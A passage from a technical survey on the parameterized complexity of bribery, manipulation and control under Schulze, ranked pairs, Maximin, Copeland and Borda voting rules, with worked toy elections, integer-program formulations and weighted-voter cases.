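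Knop and colleagues expect their approach to cover many more rules, and they ask for a simple test to identify them. The approach works whenever the winner depends only on the order of the margins, as under Schulze and ranked pairs. We guess this order and add a global inequality or equation for each pair of neighbouring margins. This adds fewer than j² global conditions, with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, and there are at most j^O(j²) possible orders. The bound for Copeland therefore also holds for Schulze, ranked pairs and Maximin, although this extension does not come from a published paper.

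## Solving these problems when there are few candidates: Schulze and ranked pairs

For Maximin, it is enough to guess each candidate's worst opponent, and for Copeland the result of each contest. Schulze and ranked pairs need more detailed guesses, because their winners depend on how margins in different parts of the graph compare. In 2012, two years before Yang's general theorem, Hemaspaandra and colleagues found suitable guesses, which they call certification frameworks. Each framework is a pattern of comparisons between margins that proves who wins, and an integer program checks whether the attack can produce that pattern.

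### Too little information or too many graphs

In the 34-voter election, b beats c by 8, c beats d by 8, a beats d by 6, d beats b by 6, a beats c by 4 and b beats a by 2. Schulze's rule elects a, and ranked pairs elects b. If b beat a by 10 instead of 2, Schulze's rule would elect b, because b's direct path to a would be stronger than a's path through d to b. If instead d beat b by 8 and b beat c by 6, ranked pairs would elect a. Neither change reverses a contest, so knowing who beats whom is not enough to determine the winner under either rule.

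The weighted majority graph determines the winner, but there are too many possible graphs to search through them all. With n voters, each margin can take n + 1 values. Four candidates have six margins, which allows up to (n + 1)⁶ graphs, or about 10¹⁸ for a thousand voters. For j candidates the exponent is j(j − 1)/2, so searching through all graphs would at best give an XP algorithm.

The search would be possible if no margin could exceed some fixed constant. Hemaspaandra and colleagues consider this case unnatural, because every head-to-head contest would have to stay close however many people voted. Even with such small margins, attacks can be hard when there are many candidates. Menton and Singh's proof that adding candidates is hard under Schulze uses no margin above 4. Hemaspaandra and colleagues also give a bound of 2 for deleting candidates, but they took it from the proof that turned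 out to contain an error, and the corrected proof uses margins of 4.

They also could not express either rule in a single integer program. They needed a guess that would let them determine the winner with linear inequalities, and the number of possible guesses had to depend only on the number of candidates.

### Certifying a Schulze winner

A Schulze framework names a set of winners and gives a reason for each candidate's result:

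- **If a is a winner**, the framework picks a path from a to each rival b, called the strong path. On every path from b back to a, it picks one arrow, called the weak link. The margin of each weak link must be at most the margin of every arrow on the strong path.
- **If a is not a winner**, the framework names one rival b who eliminates a. It picks a strong path from b to a and a weak link on every path from a to b. Here the weak links must be strictly smaller than every arrow on the strong path.

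Only paths that visit no candidate twice matter. A path is as strong as its weakest link, so these comparisons show whether b beats a, meaning that b's strongest path to a is stronger than a's strongest path to b.

To certify in the 34-voter election that a is at least level with b, we can take a → d → b as the strong path. Both of its arrows have a margin of 6. Candidate b has five paths back:

| Path from b to a | Weak link | Margin of the weak link |
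|---|---|---|
| b → a | b → a | 2 |
| b → c → a | c → a | −4 |
| b → d → a | d → a | −6 |
| b → c → d → a | d → a | −6 |
| b → d → c → a | c → a | −4 |

There are three different weak links and two arrows on the strong path, so this part of the framework consists of six inequalities. Each inequality requires one arrow to be no stronger than another, without specifying their strengths, so the same pattern works for an election with a million voters.

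### The bribery program

The algorithm goes through all frameworks that give the briber the desired result. For each one it writes an integer program, and it accepts as soon as one of the programs has a solution. The briber can read from the solution which ballots to change. Contradictory frameworks don't lead to a wrong answer, because their programs have no solution.

Number the vote types from 1 to j!, and let nᵢ be the number of voters who start with type i. The unknown mᵢ,ₗ is the number of voters whom the briber moves from type i to type l. The first conditions keep the bribery legal:

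- mᵢ,ₗ ≥ 0 for all i and l
- for every i, the sum of mᵢ,ₗ over all l is at most nᵢ
- the sum of all mᵢ,ₗ is at most k, the budget

Hemaspaandra and colleagues print the second condition with a misplaced index. The program allows mᵢ,ᵢ to be positive, but a positive value only wastes money on voters who keep their ballots.

After the bribery, the number of ballots of type i is

Nᵢ = nᵢ − (sum of mᵢ,ₗ over all l) + (sum of mₗ,ᵢ over all l).

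The margin of a over b is then

D(a, b) = (sum of Nᵢ over the types that rank a above b) − (sum of Nᵢ over the types that rank b above a).

Each comparison in the framework becomes one inequality in the program. The inequality is D(a, b) ≥ D(c, d) if the first margin must be at least the second, and D(a, b) ≥ D(c, d) + 1 if it must be strictly larger. These inequalities are linear in the unknowns because the nᵢ and k are given numbers.

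Suppose a briber wants b to be a joint Schulze winner of the 34-voter election and can change one ballot. One framework uses the arrow b → a as b's strong path to a, and picks a → b, c → b and d → b as the weak links on a's paths to b. This gives three inequalities:

- D(b, a) ≥ D(a, b)
- D(b, a) ≥ D(c, b)
- D(b, a) ≥ D(d, b)

Before the bribery, the last inequality fails because b beats a by only 2 while d beats b by 6. Let m be the number of voters moved from a > d > b > c to b > d > a > c, and set all other unknowns to 0. Then D(b, a) = 2 + 2m and D(d, b) = 6 − 2m, so the inequality holds once m is at least 1. Candidate b already has paths of strength 8 to c and d, and neither has a path back that strong, so one bribe is enough. If b has to win alone, the inequality becomes 2 + 2m ≥ 6 − 2m + 1, and this plan needs two bribes.

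The program has (j!)² unknowns, so bribery is fixed-parameter tractable for Schulze by Lenstra's theorem. This remains true if the input gives only the number of voters of each type, which takes far less space than a list of ballots. The method also works for weighted voters and individual prices if there are only a few different weights and prices.

### Certifying a ranked pairs winner

Ranked pairs proceeds in steps, so its framework is a guess at what happens at each step of the count. It first specifies who wins each head-to-head contest, or whether the contest is a tie. It then specifies which pair the rule considers at each step, and whether the rule skips that pair because earlier steps have already settled the order of the two candidates. If the rule does not skip the pair, the framework also specifies which candidate the rule places above the other. Dorn and Schlotter had remarked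 that their method for swap bribery should apply to ranked pairs, but they gave no details.

The program has the same unknowns as for Schulze. Its inequalities must ensure that the guessed results are right and that each pair really comes next. Pairs with equal margins need care, because the tie order decides which of the two comes first.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues illustrate this with candidates 1, 2, 3 and 4. When two pairs have equal margins, the rule takes them in the order {3, 4}, {2, 4}, {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {1, 2}. When two candidates tie head to head, the one with the higher number is placed above the other.

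Suppose the history starts with the pair {1, 4} and places 4 above 1. Since the tie order also favours 4, the program only requires D(4, 1) ≥ D(1, 4). If the tie order favoured 1, the program would require D(4, 1) ≥ D(1, 4) + 1.

The pair {1, 4} must also come before the other five. It precedes {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2} in the tie order, so an equal margin is enough against these. It comes after {3, 4} and {2, 4}, so it needs a strictly larger margin than theirs. Each pair has two arrows, which gives six comparisons of the form D(4, 1) ≥ D(a, b) and four of the form D(4, 1) ≥ D(a, b) + 1. (Hemaspaandra and colleagues describe these last four as strict but print them without the 1.) If we use the guessed results to compare D(4, 1) with only the stronger arrow of each pair, we need just three comparisons of the first form and two of the second.

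The history continues with {1, 3}, placing 1 above 3, and then {3, 4}, which the rule skips because 4 is already above 1 and 1 above 3. To complete the example, let the rule consider {2, 4} next and place 2 above 4:

| Pair considered | Result | Equal margin is enough against | Larger margin necessary against |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 4} | 4 above 1 | {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {1, 2} | {3, 4}, {2, 4} |
| {1, 3} | 1 above 3 | {1, 2} | {3, 4}, {2, 4}, {2, 3} |
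| {3, 4} | skipped | {2, 4}, {2, 3}, {1, 2} | – |
| {2, 4} | 2 above 4 | {2, 3}, {1, 2} | – |

The ranking is now 2 > 4 > 1 > 3, so the rule skips the last two pairs and elects 2. The program still checks that the skipped pair {3, 4} came up at the right time. Hemaspaandra and colleagues mention that the program could omit this check if it also ignored such pairs in all other comparisons.

We can shorten the list further by comparing only neighbouring pairs in the history, because if each pair comes before the next one, it also comes before all later ones. With four candidates, five such comparisons are enough to confirm the whole order, and six more inequalities confirm who wins each contest.

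### Changing the program for other attacks

The other attacks on voters use the same frameworks and comparisons between margins, and differ only in the unknowns and the formula for the number of ballots. One unknown vᵢ per vote type is enough.

| Attack | Meaning of vᵢ | Ballots of type i that count | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding voters | pool voters admitted | nᵢ + vᵢ | vᵢ ≤ number of type i in the pool; sum of all vᵢ ≤ k |
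| Deleting voters | voters removed | nᵢ − vᵢ | vᵢ ≤ nᵢ; sum of all vᵢ ≤ k |
| Splitting voters | voters in the first group | vᵢ in the first group, nᵢ − vᵢ in the second | vᵢ ≤ nᵢ |
| Manipulation | manipulators casting type i | nᵢ + vᵢ | sum of all vᵢ = size of the coalition |

All the vᵢ must also be at least 0.

When the voters are split into two groups, the algorithm goes through pairs of frameworks, one for each group, and puts both sets of inequalities into the same program. The two frameworks determine the first-round winners, and therefore which candidates reach the final under either tie rule. Splitting the voters is therefore fixed-parameter tractable for ranked pairs, although it is apparently still open whether the problem is NP-complete when the number of candidates is unlimited.

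Manipulation is in P for Schulze, so only ranked pairs needs a fixed-parameter algorithm for it. Hemaspaandra and colleagues treat manipulation of ranked pairs as a problem of adding voters. If there are M manipulators, the pool contains M voters of every type, and the chair must add exactly M of them, because the usual limit of at most M would let manipulators abstain.

A simpler method for ranked pairs avoids integer programming. The manipulators can all cast the final ranking they want as their ballot, so to make p win with four candidates, they only need to try the six ballots that rank p first, all casting the same ballot and running the rule each time. To stop p from winning, they try the other 18. The method is fixed-parameter tractable because with j candidates there are at most j! ballots to try.

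For attacks on the list of candidates, brute force is enough, as it is for the other rules.

### How large the search is with four candidates

Four candidates give 24 vote types, so the bribery program has 24² = 576 unknowns. The number of Schulze frameworks is a bigger surprise.

There are five paths from any one of the four candidates to any other: one with a single arrow, two with two arrows and two with three. A comparison between two candidates therefore allows five choices of strong path. Each of the five paths back can have its weak link at any of its arrows, which gives 1 · 2 · 2 · 3 · 3 = 36 choices of weak links. One comparison therefore has 5 · 36 = 180 possible patterns.

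A framework that certifies p as the only winner compares p with three rivals, which gives 180³, or about 5.8 million, combinations. It must also show why each rival loses. Each loss involves one of three possible opponents and one of 180 patterns, which multiplies the count by 540³, or about 157 million. The total is about 9 · 10¹⁴ frameworks, each with its own integer program. If p only has to be among the winners, the rivals may be winners too, and the number rises to about 10²⁷.

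The search is far larger with five candidates, because there are 16 paths between any two of them and nearly 24 million ways to choose the weak links. A single comparison therefore has about 380 million patterns. The bribery program grows to 14,400 unknowns.

The individual programs are also slow to solve. Kannan's bound d^O(d) is about 10¹⁵⁹⁰ steps for 576 unknowns, if we ignore the hidden constant in the exponent. Hemaspaandra and colleagues say that the constant factor is too large for practical use, although the running time grows only moderately with the number of voters. Knop and colleagues consider algorithms of this kind impractical even for very few candidates.

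Another way to solve the programs takes less time when there are many unknowns. In *A Unifying Framework for Manipulation Problems*, Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2018) consider any goal that can be stated as linear inequalities in the numbers of voters of each type. They show how to find the cheapest way to reach it, with a running time that grows exponentially with the number of inequalities but only polynomially with the number of types. They do not discuss Schulze or ranked pairs, but a certification framework is exactly such a list of inequalities. The method is faster when the list is short, and the eleven inequalities that confirm a ranked pairs history with four candidates are a good starting point.

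### Smaller frameworks

An appendix to the paper by Hemaspaandra and colleagues describes an alternative framework for Schulze, which an anonymous referee suggested. This framework is a table that compares the margins of every pair of arrows in the graph, as in Yang's theorem, and does not specify any paths.

Only 423,857 of these tables can occur with four candidates, far fewer than the number of original frameworks. The table is particularly useful when the chair splits the voters into two groups, because the algorithm must then determine all the winners in both. There are about 1.8 · 10¹¹ pairs of possible tables, compared with about 10⁵⁴ pairs of the original frameworks.

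If a table has no contradictions, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm can find the winners from it in polynomial time, because the algorithm only ever takes the larger or smaller of two margins. Hemaspaandra and colleagues say that this step might take exponential time, since the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of candidates, but that this would not matter for fixed-parameter tractability.

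We can also make the original framework smaller, using arguments that do not come from a published paper. A sole Schulze winner is a candidate who strictly beats every rival, so we can drop the explanations of why the rivals lose and make p's own comparisons strict. This reduces the number of frameworks from 9 · 10¹⁴ to 180³, or about 5.8 million.

We can also reduce the number of choices for the weak links. In the bribery example, the weak links were the three arrows from the group {a, c, d} to b. In general, x has no path to p stronger than w exactly when some group of candidates contains x but not p and no arrow leaving the group is stronger than w. If there is no such path, x and the candidates it can reach through arrows stronger than w form such a group. With four candidates, four groups contain x but not p, so we can replace the 36 choices of weak links with four choices of a group.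 Each comparison then has 5 · 4 = 20 patterns, and three comparisons together have 20³ = 8,000.

Stopping p from winning takes even less work, because only one rival has to succeed. With three rivals and 20 patterns for each, an auditor can find the margin of victory in a four-candidate Schulze election by solving 60 integer programs, each of which minimises the number of changed ballots, and taking the smallest result.

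We can also reduce the number of unknowns from 576 to 24. Like manipulators, bribed voters can all cast the same ballot with p at the top under both rules, so the only unknowns are how many voters of each type to bribe. For Schulze, we run the program once for each of the six ballots that rank p first.

For ranked pairs, the common ballot can be the final ranking, which the guessed history already determines. With four candidates there are six pairs, which can be ordered in 6! = 720 ways. The tie order settles every head-to-head tie, so it is enough to guess which candidate comes out ahead in each pair. This gives 720 · 2⁶ = 46,080 histories, a quarter of which put p at the top. The original framework counts ties as a separate outcome, so it has up to 720 · 3⁶ = 524,880 histories.

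| Bribery with four candidates, p must win alone | Integer programs | Unknowns in each |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze, original framework | about 9 · 10¹⁴ | 576 |
| Schulze, only p's comparisons | 5,832,000 | 576 |
| Schulze, groups instead of weak links | 8,000 | 576 |
| Schulze, groups and a common ballot | 48,000 | 24 |
| Ranked pairs, original framework | at most 524,880 | 576 |
| Ranked pairs, shorter histories and a common ballot | 11,520 | 24 |

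Programs with 24 unknowns are small for ordinary optimisation software, so the bribery problem with four candidates can probably be solved in practice. With five candidates there are 120 unknowns, and the number of Schulze patterns rises to 128 for each comparison, or about 270 million combinations for the four rivals together.

### What is left of the case for ranked pairs

Parkes and Xia recommended ranked pairs partly because it resists more attacks than Schulze. Hemaspaandra and colleagues reply that both rules' resistance is fragile, since every attack in that comparison is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates. In their view, someone worried about attacks on Schulze would be no safer with ranked pairs.

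The running times above weaken this reply, because an algorithm that must solve 9 · 10¹⁴ integer programs for four candidates is hardly a threat to an election. But most attacks, such as adding, deleting or bribing voters with an unlimited budget, are NP-hard under both rules, so ranked pairs has no advantage over Schulze there.

Ranked pairs is harder to attack than Schulze in three respects. Manipulation is NP-complete instead of being in P, and so is the problem of stopping a candidate by adding others. Bribery can be NP-complete even if the briber may change only one vote, whereas it is in P for Schulze under any constant budget. With few candidates, an attacker can overcome all three obstacles by trying every possibility, without integer programming:

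- A coalition that wants p to win tries the (j − 1)! ballots with p at the top.
- A chair who can add candidates tries at most 2ʲ sets.
- A briber who can change one vote tries each vote type in combination with each new ballot, which makes at most (j!)² attempts.

For four candidates, this means at most 6 ballots, 16 sets and 576 bribes. With ten candidates, a coalition has to try 362,880 ballots, each taking roughly a thousand steps to evaluate, and an ordinary computer can do this easily. With twenty candidates, there are about 10¹⁷ ballots with p at the top, too many for a realistic exhaustive search. The NP-hardness of manipulation can give ranked pairs an advantage over Schulze only in elections of about that size or larger, where the polynomial-time algorithm for manipulating Schulze still works.

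## Voters with unequal weights

The algorithms for few candidates treat voters with the same ranking as interchangeable. This no longer works when votes have different weights, because it then matters which voter casts which ballot. Examples of weighted voting in *Weighted Electoral Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) include shareholder meetings, the US Electoral College, parliaments in which parties vote as blocks, and rural Sweden after 1866, where the wealthiest voters had up to 5,000 votes each.

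A vote of weight w counts as w identical votes, so margins and winners are defined as before.

### Splitting a coalition's weight in half

Suppose seven voters rank a > b > p and seven rank b > a > p. Under Borda, a and b have 21 points each and p has none. Four manipulators with weights 5, 4, 3 and 2 want p to be at least a joint winner. They all rank p first, which gives p 28 points. Each then ranks either a or b second, which gives that rival points equal to the manipulator's weight. These second-place points total 14, and neither rival can gain more than 7 without overtaking p, so each must gain exactly 7. The manipulators can achieve this if those with weights 5 and 2 rank a second and the other two rank b second.

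If the weights are 6, 4, 2 and 2, the total is still 14, but no group of manipulators has a combined weight of 7. One rival therefore gets at least 8 points and p loses. Fourteen manipulators of weight 1 could avoid this by splitting into two groups of 7.

The partition problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and it is NP-complete. In *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, Conitzer and Sandholm use it to prove that weighted manipulation is NP-complete for Borda with only three candidates. Their election has slightly different numbers because p has to win alone.

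The problem is hard only if the weights are large enough to have many digits. We can solve the partition problem by going through the numbers one at a time and keeping a list of every sum that some group of them adds up to. For a parliament with 600 seats, this list never has more than 601 entries. With more candidates, the list has to record how much weight each ranking receives, but for any fixed number of candidates its length is still polynomial in the total weight.

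### Maximin and Copeland

Under Maximin, the problem is not hard with three candidates. Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm, in *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?*, prove that if the manipulators can make p win, they can do so by all casting the same ballot. Suppose p wins with every manipulator ranking p first. At least one rival, say a, must get no more votes against p than against the other rival, b. Otherwise, whichever rival gets at least half the votes against the other would get even more against p, and p would lose. All manipulators can therefore rank a second. Candidate a's score is still the number of votes a gets against p, and b's score cannot rise, so p still wins.

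With four candidates, weighted manipulation of Maximin is NP-complete. In an instance of Conitzer and Sandholm's election, the manipulators have weights 10, 8, 6 and 4 and rank p first. For p to win alone, a can gain at most 14 votes against c, b can gain at most 14 against a, and c cannot gain any against b. Every manipulator must therefore rank b above c. Each must also rank a above c or b above a, because ranking c above a and a above b would put c above b. The manipulators' total weight is 28, so a must gain exactly 14 votes against c and b exactly 14 against a, which again requires splitting the manipulators into two groups of equal weight.

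The election for Copeland also has four candidates, p, a, b and c. Candidate p beats a and b, both of them beat c, and c beats p, all by margins too large for the manipulators to overturn. Candidates a and b tie. Candidate p has two points, and a or b would also have two points if either beat the other. So p can win alone only if the manipulators preserve the tie by splitting their weight equally between a and b. The argument holds for every α below 1.

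Faliszewski and colleagues showed in 2008 that, with three candidates, the result for Copeland depends on α and on the winner model. Suppose a and b each lead p by 14 and tie with each other. Manipulators with a total weight of 14 can make p tie with both, which gives p 2α points. If a then beats b, a has 1 + α points, which is more than 2α when α is below 1. In that case p can be a joint winner only if a and b tie, which requires the manipulators to split their weight equally between them. If α = 1, p has two points and nobody can have more, so the manipulators do not need to split their weight.

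If p has to win alone, α = 0 is the difficult value. Suppose p can beat a but only tie with b. With α = 0, p has one point, and so does whoever wins the contest between a and b, so p wins alone only if a and b tie. If α is positive, p has 1 + α points, and all manipulators can simply rank a above b. *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties* (2015) finds the same thresholds when voters may have cyclic preferences.

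Copeland with α = 1, also called Llull, is still easy to manipulate with four candidates. *X THEN X* (2013) describes this as the one known case where weighted manipulation is easy for a nontrivial reason. If the winners must face one another in a runoff under the same rule, the problem becomes NP-complete, even with four candidates.

### Schulze: a common ballot removes the difficulty

Gaspers and colleagues prove that, under Schulze's rule in the nonunique-winner model, manipulators who can make a candidate a winner can do so by all casting the same ballot, whatever their weights. In their example, three manipulators with weights 10, 3 and 2 rank c > e > d > b > a, and a fourth with weight 5 ranks c > a > e > d > b. This makes c a joint winner, and c remains one if all four rank c > e > d > a > b. With j candidates, a program can therefore try each of the j! rankings as the coalition's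 shared ballot, so the manipulation problem is fixed-parameter tractable in j.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues' theorem does not cover a coalition that wants p to be the only winner, or one that wants to prevent p from winning in either winner model. They left these three cases open, except when the manipulators have only a few different weights. They were cautious partly because Menton and Singh had stated that, in the unique-winner model, manipulators cannot always succeed by all casting the same ballot, even when they could succeed with different ones.

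Müller and Kosub settled all three cases. Their algorithm for making p win runs in polynomial time in either model, for any number of candidates and any weights. It avoids the small steps that can make the earlier algorithm by Gaspers and colleagues exponentially slow when weights are large. Parkes and Xia's algorithm for stopping p already gives every manipulator the same ballot, so it needs only minor changes to handle weighted votes.

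### Ranked pairs: a threshold that does not hold

Under ranked pairs, weighted manipulation to make p win is solvable in polynomial time for up to four candidates, as Hemaspaandra and colleagues report. They also report that it is NP-complete for five or more, but their proof of this contains an error.

Both proofs first show that every manipulator can rank p at the top. Suppose p wins although some manipulator ranks p directly below a. If this manipulator swaps the two, only the margin between p and a changes. Ranked pairs then processes p's victory over a earlier, or a's victory over p later. Since p already finishes above a, the final ranking stays the same. Repeating such swaps brings p to the top of the ballot.

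With four candidates, the manipulators only have to order three rivals. The proof considers each way ranked pairs can order these rivals and shows that all manipulators can use the final ranking as their ballot.

The proof for five candidates uses an election with p, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂. After all manipulators have ranked p first, the relevant margins are as follows:

- b₁ beats a₂ and b₂ beats a₁, both by a very large margin
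- p beats a₁ and a₂ by 4
- b₁ and b₂ beat p by 2
- a₁ beats b₁ by 4 if all manipulators rank a₁ above b₁, and a₂ beats b₂ by 4 if they all rank a₂ above b₂

Contrary to the proof, p loses even when the manipulators' weights can be split equally. With half the weight supporting b₁ over b₂ and the other half supporting b₂ over b₁, these two candidates tie. The proof then relies on ranked pairs locking in both a₁ over b₁ and a₂ over b₂, which would place p above b₁ and b₂. But a₁ → b₁ → a₂ → b₂ → a₁ is a cycle, and the rule first locks in the two larger victories, b₁ over a₂ and b₂ over a₁. It can then lock in only one of the other two, so either b₁ or b₂ stays above p.

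No other construction can prove the claim unless P = NP. We can treat a manipulator of weight w as w unweighted manipulators. As in the unweighted case, they can all submit the final ranking, so it is enough to try each possible ballot as their shared vote. Weighted manipulation of ranked pairs is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates, for both goals and any weights. This correction does not come from a published paper.

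### The thresholds compared

The table gives the number of candidates at which weighted manipulation becomes hard. Stopping p from winning is still easy under Borda, Copeland and Maximin, because the method for unweighted votes also works here.

| Rule | Make p win: polynomial | Make p win: NP-complete | Stop p from winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 2 candidates | 3 or more | P |
| Maximin | up to 3 | 4 or more | P |
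| Copeland, α < 1, p among the winners | 2 | 3 or more | P |
| Copeland, α = 0, p the only winner | 2 | 3 or more | P |
| Copeland, 0 < α < 1, p the only winner | up to 3 | 4 or more | P |
| Copeland, α = 1 | up to 4 | apparently open from 5 on | P |
| Schulze | any number | – | P |
| Ranked pairs, fixed tie order | any fixed number (unpublished; 5 or more published as NP-complete) | if the number is unlimited | polynomial for any fixed number (unpublished), NP-complete if unlimited |

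### Bribery with a few different weights and prices

When voters have both weights and prices, bribery is hard even with only two candidates. Suppose four voters with weights 5, 4, 3 and 2 prefer a to p, and one voter of weight 1 prefers p. Each of the four charges their weight, and the briber can spend 7. To make p win, the briber must change votes with a total weight of at least 7, and so must find a group whose weights add up to exactly 7. This is the partition problem again, and it applies to all five rules, since they all elect the majority's choice between two candidates. The briber could buy the cheapest votes first if only the prices differed, or the heaviest first if only the weights differed.

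Hemaspaandra and colleagues show that weighted and priced bribery is fixed-parameter tractable for Schulze and ranked pairs if the parameter combines three numbers: the candidates, the different weights and the different prices. Their certification frameworks stay the same. The integer program needs more unknowns, because it has to distinguish voters by weight and price as well as by ranking:

- m(i, l, w, q) is the number of voters with weight w and price q whom the briber moves from ranking i to ranking l.
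- For each i, w and q, the sum of these numbers over all l is at most the number of such voters.
- The sum of q · m(i, l, w, q) over all moves is at most the budget.
- In the formula for each margin, a ballot of weight w counts w times.

With four candidates, three weights and two prices, the program has 24² · 3 · 2 = 3,456 unknowns instead of 576. The weights and prices appear only as coefficients, so they can be very large as long as there are few distinct values. If all votes count equally, there can be any number of different prices, because the n-fold programs described earlier allow each voter a separate price.

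For manipulation, only the manipulators' weights have to take few different values. The other voters' ballots are fixed, so the program can add them up in advance. Its unknowns are the numbers of manipulators of each weight who cast each ranking. This method is no longer necessary for Schulze and ranked pairs, since the manipulators can all cast the same ranking, but the programs for Borda, Maximin and Copeland can use the same unknowns.

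In the Borda example with weights 6, 4, 2 and 2, let x₆, x₄ and x₂ be the numbers of manipulators of each weight who rank a second. The conditions on a and b together require 6x₆ + 4x₄ + 2x₂ = 7, which has no solution because the left side is even.

### Adding and deleting weighted voters

A chair cannot choose the ballots of added voters, so a common ballot does not help. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra prove that making p win by adding or deleting weighted voters is NP-complete under every Condorcet-consistent rule, including Schulze and ranked pairs, even with three candidates.

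For adding voters, one instance of their election has two registered voters, one of weight 1 who ranks p > a > b and one of weight 14 who ranks b > p > a. Four voters in the pool, with weights 10, 8, 6 and 4, all rank a > p > b. The Condorcet winner depends on the total weight that the chair adds:

| Added weight | Votes for p against b | Votes for p against a | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
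| 12 or less | at most 13 to 14 | at least 15 to 12 | b |
| 14 | 15 to 14 | 15 to 14 | p |
| 16 or more | at least 17 to 14 | at most 15 to 16 | a |

The chair therefore has to add exactly half the weight in the pool, even without a limit on how many voters can be added. If the same four voters were manipulators, they could all rank p first.

In the problem of control by deleting voters, all six voters are registered and the chair may remove up to four. Removing the voter of weight 14 would make *a* the Condorcet winner, so the chair has to remove voters who rank *a* first until exactly half of their total weight is left.

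Borda is also hard to control with three candidates. Suppose one registered voter of weight 7 ranks b > p > a, and the voters in the pool, with weights 5, 4, 3 and 2, rank a > p > b. If the chair adds voters with total weight L, then a has 2L points, p has 7 + L and b has 14. Candidate p is a joint winner only if L = 7, so adding the heaviest voters first can overshoot. Preventing p from winning under Borda is still easy, because the method for unweighted votes works once each ballot's effect is multiplied by its weight.

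As with bribery, control by adding or deleting voters becomes fixed-parameter tractable for Schulze and ranked pairs if the parameter also includes the number of different weights. Brute force works equally well for attacks on the list of candidates whether or not the votes are weighted.

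## When the budget, the number of voters or the number of parties is small

An election can have too many candidates for the algorithms in the last few sections but still be small in another way. The chair may be able to add only a few candidates, a hiring committee may have only five voters, or hundreds of politicians may belong to six parties that each nominate one candidate.

With a small budget k, brute force gives an XP algorithm, because the chair can try every set of at most k candidates or voters. With 500 applicants, there are about 21 million sets to try for three additions and about 2 · 10¹³ for six. In the running time of a fixed-parameter algorithm, the exponent of the input size could not depend on k.

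### Adding at most k candidates

The reductions from exact cover do not settle whether a fixed-parameter algorithm exists when the budget is the parameter. In those reductions, a budget of k corresponds to 3k elements, which can form only a limited number of different triples. A program can try every choice of k triples in time that depends mainly on k, so exact cover is fixed-parameter tractable in k. A proof of hardness has to start from a problem in which the number of items can grow while k stays small.

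Hemaspaandra and colleagues use hitting set. Given a collection of sets and a number k, the task is to find at most k elements such that every set contains at least one of them. This is set cover with the roles of sets and elements exchanged, and it is W[2]-complete. In their Schulze election, p and one candidate for each set are registered, and the pool has one newcomer for each element. The margins are:

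- each set beats p by 2
- p beats each newcomer by 2
- each newcomer beats the sets that contain its element by 2
- all other pairs tie

In an example with k = 2, the sets are S₁ = {t, u}, S₂ = {u, v} and S₃ = {v, w}. Each set has a path of strength 2 to p, and no path can be stronger. So p is among the winners exactly when it has a path of strength 2 to every set.

| Newcomers admitted | Strongest path from p to S₁ | to S₂ | to S₃ | Is p among the winners? |
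|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | −2 | −2 | −2 | no |
| u | 2 | 2 | 0 | no |
| t and u | 2 | 2 | 0 | no |
| u and v | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| t and v | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |

The chair's limit is the same k as in the hitting set problem, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for the chair's problem would also solve hitting set. Control by adding candidates is therefore W[2]-hard for Schulze in the nonunique-winner model. If we raise the strength of p's victories over the newcomers and the newcomers' victories over the sets to 4, the same election works for the unique-winner model and for ranked pairs, although this variant is not from a published paper.

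### Adding at most k voters

Hemaspaandra and colleagues state that control by adding voters and control by deleting voters are also W[2]-hard for Schulze. They do not write out the reductions, but suggest using the exact cover elections of Parkes and Xia with the same form of ballots. This would not quite work for adding voters, because each new ballot in those elections helps the elements of its triple against the chair's candidate, so the chair has to avoid choosing an element twice. Hitting set, however, requires each set to be hit at least once.

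Swapping two groups on each ballot solves the problem. Suppose p beats d by 10, d beats every set by 30, every set beats p by 12, and the sets tie with one another. The pool voter for an element ranks the sets without that element first, then p, then d, then the sets with it. Each added voter raises p's margin over d by 1. The voter also raises a set's margin over p by 1 if the set lacks the voter's element, and lowers it by 1 otherwise.

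If the chair admits the voters for u and v, p beats d by 12, while S₁ and S₃ beat p by 12 and S₂ beats p by 10. Together, u and v hit all three sets, and p is a joint winner. If the chair admits only the voter for u, p beats d by 11 but S₃ beats p by 13.

### The budget under Maximin, Copeland and Borda

Under these rules, the small elections given earlier for adding candidates need hardly any change. They only require the chosen triples to contain every element, so sets of any size can replace the triples. (For Borda, the margins have to grow with k.)

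For Maximin, Liu and Zhu proved that adding candidates is W[2]-hard and that adding or deleting voters is W[1]-hard. Deleting candidates is in P for every budget. For Copeland, Betzler and Uhlmann proved that adding and deleting candidates are both W[2]-complete, and *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* reports that this holds for any α if no contest is a tie. Betzler and Uhlmann also found that, for α = 1, deleting candidates is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates who beat p.

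Liu and Zhu showed that constructive control of Borda by adding voters is W[2]-hard, and asked about deleting voters. Zhou and colleagues answered this in 2024, proving that constructive control by deleting voters, adding candidates or deleting candidates is also W[2]-hard. The four destructive versions are in P.

Zhou and colleagues also study Borda elections in which each voter ranks at most t candidates and leaves the others tied at the bottom. Adding or deleting voters is in P for t ≤ 2 and NP-hard for t ≥ 3, but it is fixed-parameter tractable in t and the budget combined. Adding or deleting candidates is easy for t = 1 but W[2]-hard in the budget for every fixed t ≥ 2. One reason for the difference is that k voters rank at most k · t candidates in total, whereas every voter may rank the same candidate.

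W[2]-hardness also limits approximation. Suppose an algorithm could find a successful set of additions at most 1 + ε times as large as the smallest, in time f(1/ε) times a polynomial. With ε = 1/(k + 1), it would return at most k additions whenever k are enough, and so solve the exact problem in FPT time. Gurski and Ross therefore rule out such algorithms for adding and deleting candidates under Copeland with α = 0 and α = 1, unless FPT = W[2].

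A small budget does even less to make bribery tractable under ranked pairs. For some tie orders, bribery is NP-hard even when the briber may change only one vote, so it is para-NP-hard when parameterized by the budget.

### Few voters: easy to choose voters

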